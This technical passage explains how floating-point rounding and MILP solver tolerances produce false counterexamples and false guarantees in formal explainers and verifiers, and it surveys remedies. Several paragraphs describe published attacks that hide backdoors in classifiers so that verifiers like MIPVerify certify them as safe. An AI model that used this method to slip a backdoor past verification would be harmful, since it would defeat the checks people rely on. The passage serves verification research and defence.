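MILP solvers accept solutions that slightly violate the constraints. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives default tolerances of 0.000001 for linear constraints and 0.00001 for integrality. A 0/1 variable with the value 0.00001 therefore counts as 0.

This small error can become large in a big-M constraint. An encoder might bound a neuron's output y with y ≤ 1,000,000·a, where an inactive neuron should have a = 0 and therefore y = 0. With a = 0.00001, the solver can set y to 10. Gurobi calls such leaks "trickle flows".

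In the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, x₂ = 1 guarantees class 2. With bounds of −1,000,000 and 1,000,000 on neuron 1, the solver may still return x₁ = 0 as a counterexample. Neuron 1 should output 0 there, but the solver's tolerance lets it output 10, which exceeds class 2's score of 2. The explainer would then keep x₁ in the explanation unnecessarily. Running the network on (0, 1) reveals the mistake, because the prediction is still class 2. With the correct upper bound of 5, the tolerance lets neuron 1 output at most 0.00005, which is too little for class 1 to win.

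The tolerance only adds solutions, so in an entailment check it can cause a false counterexample but not, by itself, a false guarantee.

Reducing the tolerance is not always safer. Even the minimum, 0.000000001, would allow a leak of 0.001 in this example. Gurobi's *IntFeasTol* warns that very tight tolerances can significantly increase the running time. *GUROBI MIP Integrality*, from the documentation of AIMMS, an optimisation package that uses Gurobi, adds that if the tolerance is too small, the solver may falsely conclude that no solution exists. In an entailment check, that would be a false guarantee. Gurobi recommends a separate setting, IntegralityFocus, which makes the solver work harder to avoid solutions that rely on the tolerance. Tight neuron bounds reduce the leak directly.

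### False guarantees from a MILP solver

False guarantees can arise when a solver adds numbers of very different sizes. In double precision, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 gives 2020. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) presents a small network that exploits this effect. One of its neurons has a maximum value of ω − ω + 1, where ω is a very large weight. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets the right answer. A MILP solver may rearrange the sum and get 0, and so miss one of the network's two classes.

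Zombori and colleagues tested the network with MIPVerify, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. The network has one input between 0 and 1, and they asked whether any input within distance 1 of 0.75 gets a different class from 0.75 itself. This range covers the whole domain, so the query amounts to an entailment check with no features fixed. A counterexample exists, but MIPVerify reported that none existed for any of the 8,500 parameter combinations, whether the solver was Gurobi, CPLEX or the open-source GLPK. An explainer using this result would have concluded that the network always predicts the same class.

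The same trick can hide a backdoor in a realistic network. Zombori and colleagues modified a classifier for handwritten digits so that its prediction changes whenever the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then used MIPVerify to check whether changing each pixel by up to 0.1 could cause an error. MIPVerify reported that it could for 4.38% of the test images, the same as without the backdoor, but the correct figure was 100%. A correct explanation of this network's predictions would have to include the top left pixel, but an explainer that relied on MIPVerify could drop it.

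The attack needs products of weights above about 10¹⁶, so it is weak evidence of how often solvers fail on ordinary networks. An attacker can make it harder to spot by spreading the large weight over 20 or 50 layers. As a defence, Zombori and colleagues changed every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The large weights then no longer cancelled exactly, which permanently disabled the backdoor in about half of the cases. In a case where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the test images. The changes did not affect the network's measured accuracy, but they protect only against this attack.

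An encoder's own rounding can cause false guarantees too if it makes a neuron's bounds slightly too narrow. The encoder should therefore round lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

### Rounding in tree ensembles

For tree ensembles, a simple formula limits the effect of rounding on the scores. If a program adds n numbers whose absolute values sum to T, the error is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)·T ≈ (n − 1)·u·T

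where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision, or about 0.00000006. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses a bound of this kind for the weighted sums in neural networks and notes that it holds for any order of addition.

For 100 leaf values of size up to 0.5, T is at most 50, and the error is at most 99 × 0.00000006 × 50, or about 0.0003. The scores of two classes can be off in opposite directions, so a rival class's lead can be wrong by up to 0.0006. If the solver proves that the largest possible lead is below −0.0006, rounding in these sums can't change the prediction. The real error is usually much smaller, because the rounding errors partly cancel. An encoder can get a tighter bound by using the largest leaf value in each tree instead of 0.5.

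In the Iris model, each score is a sum of only two leaf values, and the rounding error is below 0.00000005 per class. With petal length fixed at 1.4, the next-highest class scores 0.08159 below the predicted class, so rounding cannot invalidate the explanation {petal length}. Forests with majority voting have no rounding error in their totals, because single precision represents every whole number up to about 16.7 million exactly.

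Counting ties as counterexamples doesn't cover rounding, which can turn a small lead into a tie or a defeat. The last step of the program can also create ties. For example, in single precision the sigmoids of 20 and 30 are both exactly 1, so a program that compares probabilities would find a tie, whereas one that compares scores would find a winner.

The thresholds in the trees need similar care. XGBoost stores the threshold 2.45 as the nearest single-precision number, which is about 2.45000005. It also converts inputs to single precision, so a petal length of 2.45 becomes the same number, fails the test "less than 2.45" and leads to versicolor. A reimplementation that copies the stored threshold but keeps the input in double precision would compare 2.45 with 2.45000005 and predict setosa, so the nearest counterfactual for the setosa flower would fail. Scikit-learn's trees do mix precisions,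 comparing single-precision inputs with double-precision thresholds.

The SAT encoding remains exact under such conversions if it uses the cut points of the deployed program. Rounding never reverses the order of two inputs, so the program still divides each feature into intervals, with slightly shifted cut points. If the encoder reads the model from a text file, the file must also contain enough digits to identify each number. Nine significant decimal digits are enough for single precision.

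The MaxSAT encoding of Ignatiev and colleagues uses real-valued weights, which the solver has to add and subtract many times. The results are often exact even in double precision. This is the case if every non-zero leaf value is a single-precision number of size at least 2⁻²¹ (about 0.0000005) and all sums stay below 512, because every number in the calculation is then a multiple of 2⁻⁴⁴ and fits into the 53 binary digits of a double-precision number. If these conditions fail, scaling the weights to integers avoids rounding, as long as the solver accepts integers of that size.

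### False guarantees for trained networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that false guarantees also occur for ordinary trained networks. They checked image classifiers with MIPVerify and compared its answers with five implementations of the convolutional layers in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. Two of these ran on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors. The search for a false guarantee worked as follows:

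1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify only just confirms that no permitted change can alter the prediction.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted image that comes closest to changing the prediction.
3. Apply random changes of up to 0.0000002 to patches of that image until the implementation gives it a different class.

The search found false guarantees for all five implementations. Each implementation needed its own images because each rounds differently. The fluctuations came from rounding, not from neurons switching on or off, since every neuron stayed in the same state.

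Jia and Rinard had to search for images at the edge of a guarantee, and most inputs are further from it. But the deletion procedure also moves towards that edge. Each feature it drops becomes free to vary, so the largest possible lead of a rival class over the predicted class can only rise or stay the same. An explanation may therefore leave a smaller margin than a robustness guarantee for the same input.

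Murray showed that exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve this problem. Tobler and colleagues had proved their robustness verifier correct and made it calculate with exact fractions. It bounds how quickly the predicted class's lead can shrink as the input changes, and because this bound is conservative, it could have left enough room for the network's rounding errors. Murray still found false guarantees for all three of their trained networks, though only for tiny input changes, with a total size between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the distances normally used for these networks, a search that started from the test images found none.

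Murray then altered the digit classifier's weights to add 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancel the effect in the output layer. This makes almost no difference in real arithmetic, but in single precision it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy only fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verifier still gave guarantees for 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of these guarantees were false. For similar networks, at least 204 guarantees were false on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and at least 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 guarantees.

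Murray also describes *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), which planted backdoors that depend on the computing environment, such as the order of summation or numerical precision. A guarantee for a network on one machine may therefore not hold on another. Murray lists Marabou and α,β-CROWN among the verifiers that ignore rounding in the network and in their own calculations, so explainers that call them have the same weakness.

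### Evidence from explanations

No one seems to have published a count of explanations that fail on the deployed model because of rounding. Studies of formal explanations usually report how long the explanations are and how long they take to compute.

In 2022, the SMT and MaxSAT explainers of Ignatiev and colleagues agreed on every input. The SMT solver, Z3, normally uses exact fractions, so given this agreement, the real-valued weights in MaxSAT probably caused no errors there. But both encodings describe the ideal model, so their agreement doesn't test rounding in the deployed one. The MILP solver that Mohammadi and colleagues used to find nearest counterfactuals did show numerical instability.

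The 2025 study that found incorrect explanations from PyXAI shows why such tests are useful, although programming errors could also produce incorrect explanations. To test for rounding errors, a researcher could keep the features of an explanation fixed, find the input where another class comes closest to being predicted, and run the deployed program on that input and its neighbours. This is similar to the last two steps of Jia and Rinard's search.

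### Safety margins

The remedy that takes the least computation is a safety margin. Let E be an upper bound on how much rounding can change the difference between two scores. In an entailment check, the explainer replaces the condition that a rival wins with

S(k, x) ≥ S(c, x) − E

If no input satisfies this condition, no rival can win in the deployed program either. For the 100-tree example, E is 0.0006. With MaxSAT, the explainer drops a feature only if every rival's maximum lead is below −E, and the cost limit for early termination rises by E. Neither change makes the formula larger.

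If the solver finds an input inside the margin, the explainer can run the deployed model on it. If the class changes, the counterexample is genuine. Otherwise, a genuine counterexample may still exist, so the explainer should keep the feature. Safety margins can therefore make explanations longer.

For a neural network, the margin has to account for errors that grow from layer to layer. Leaving out the bias and some minute terms, Murray's bound on the error Dᵢ after layer i is approximately

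Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖·Dᵢ₋₁ + (nᵢ + 1)·u·‖|Wᵢ|‖·rᵢ₋₁

Wᵢ contains the layer's weights, |Wᵢ| contains their absolute values, nᵢ is the number of inputs to the layer, and rᵢ₋₁ is the largest possible length of its input vector. The norm ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The first term carries forward the error from the previous layers, and the second adds the new rounding errors.

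Murray built a robustness verifier on this bound. The table shows the percentage of test inputs it could guarantee to be robust, with and without an allowance for single-precision rounding. For the last column, the verifier also ran the network in double precision and measured the actual errors and neuron outputs at each input to tighten the bound. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, and HIGGS measurements from simulated particle collisions.

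| Dataset | Rounding ignored | Rounding bound | Bound with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST, balanced classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The rounding bound caused a small loss on most datasets but a large one on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, which makes the input vectors long compared with the changes Murray tested. The size of the network was not the reason, because another network with the same hidden layers lost only about one percentage point. Without measurements, each input took less than 8 milliseconds on a laptop, and each network needed a one-off preparation of up to about three minutes.

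An explainer could use the same formula, since the error bound depends on the inputs only through the Euclidean norm of the input vector. For 784 pixels between 0 and 1, this norm is at most 28, even when every pixel is free. Murray's verifier needs one allowance for rounding at the original input and another for the inputs around it, but an explainer needs only one because the solver bounds the exact lead directly. Measurements at a single input would probably help less in an explanation query, because free features can take values far from those of that input.

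Other ways of accounting for rounding can verify far fewer images. Murray also tested GPUPoly, a verifier that adds an error term to every product in its analysis. In single-precision mode, it verified at most 0.02% of the test images on four of five networks. In half precision, where u is 2⁻¹¹, Murray's own method gave no guarantees.

### Checkable proofs and exact solvers

A safety margin covers the model's rounding but not the solver's. For a MILP solver, a separate program can check the result with exact fractions. Suppose the solver claims that a rival's lead c·x is always negative under the constraints Ax ≤ b and l ≤ x ≤ h. It supplies a list λ of non-negative multipliers, one for each constraint. The checker then computes d = c − λA and uses

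c·x ≤ λ·b + Σⱼ max(dⱼlⱼ, dⱼhⱼ)

This bound is valid for any non-negative λ, so rounding the multipliers in the solver may weaken it slightly but can't make it wrong. For a search with branches, the proof contains one list of multipliers per final branch, and the checker also confirms that the branches cover all cases.

For the two-neuron network with x₂ = 1, the checker verifies only one inequality for each state of neuron 1, no matter how long the solver took to find these inequalities.

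An explainer needs such a proof only for the final set of features. The proof can still be long, as the results for binarized networks showed. It proves only that the constraints have no solution, so they must include the safety margin for the guarantee to apply to the deployed model.

Another option is to use an exact solver for the final check. Jia and Rinard reported in 2020 that exact MILP solvers existed but performed poorly, and that nobody had applied them to neural network verification. For tree ensembles, a general SMT solver can perform the check, and a single check should usually take less time than Z3 took to compute a whole explanation in 2022.

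### Modelling the rounding itself

The SMT theory of floating-point numbers describes every rounding step, so it can handle the model's rounding without a safety margin. A software verifier can do the same for a network written in C. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight such verifiers on 912 tasks. The table shows results for four of them, run without extra code for mathematical functions.

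| Verifier | Correct proofs | Correct counterexamples | False proofs | False alarms | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |

ESBMC made no mistakes here but left 82% of the tasks unanswered. CBMC answered more, but about a quarter of its answers were false alarms. An abductive explanation needs a proof for every feature it drops, so false alarms would make an explainer keep unnecessary features, while PeSCo's false proofs could lead to false explanations. No verifier in the table proved more than 76 tasks. According to Murray, the largest network in the benchmark had about 170,000 parameters.

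MILP solvers can also account for the network's rounding by using intervals wide enough to contain the rounded values. Murray reports that Yang, Chen and colleagues took this approach in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (2024), but tested it only on images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, propose constraint programming over continuous variables as another way to get sound results.

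A bit-level proof applies to one order of operations. Zombori and colleagues point out that parallel hardware may group the same additions in many ways, and that a guarantee has to cover all of them. A safety margin based on the general error bound covers them all, as long as the hardware follows the usual rounding rules. Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding floating-point arithmetic by deploying a quantized network, whose integer sums don't depend on the order of addition unless they overflow.
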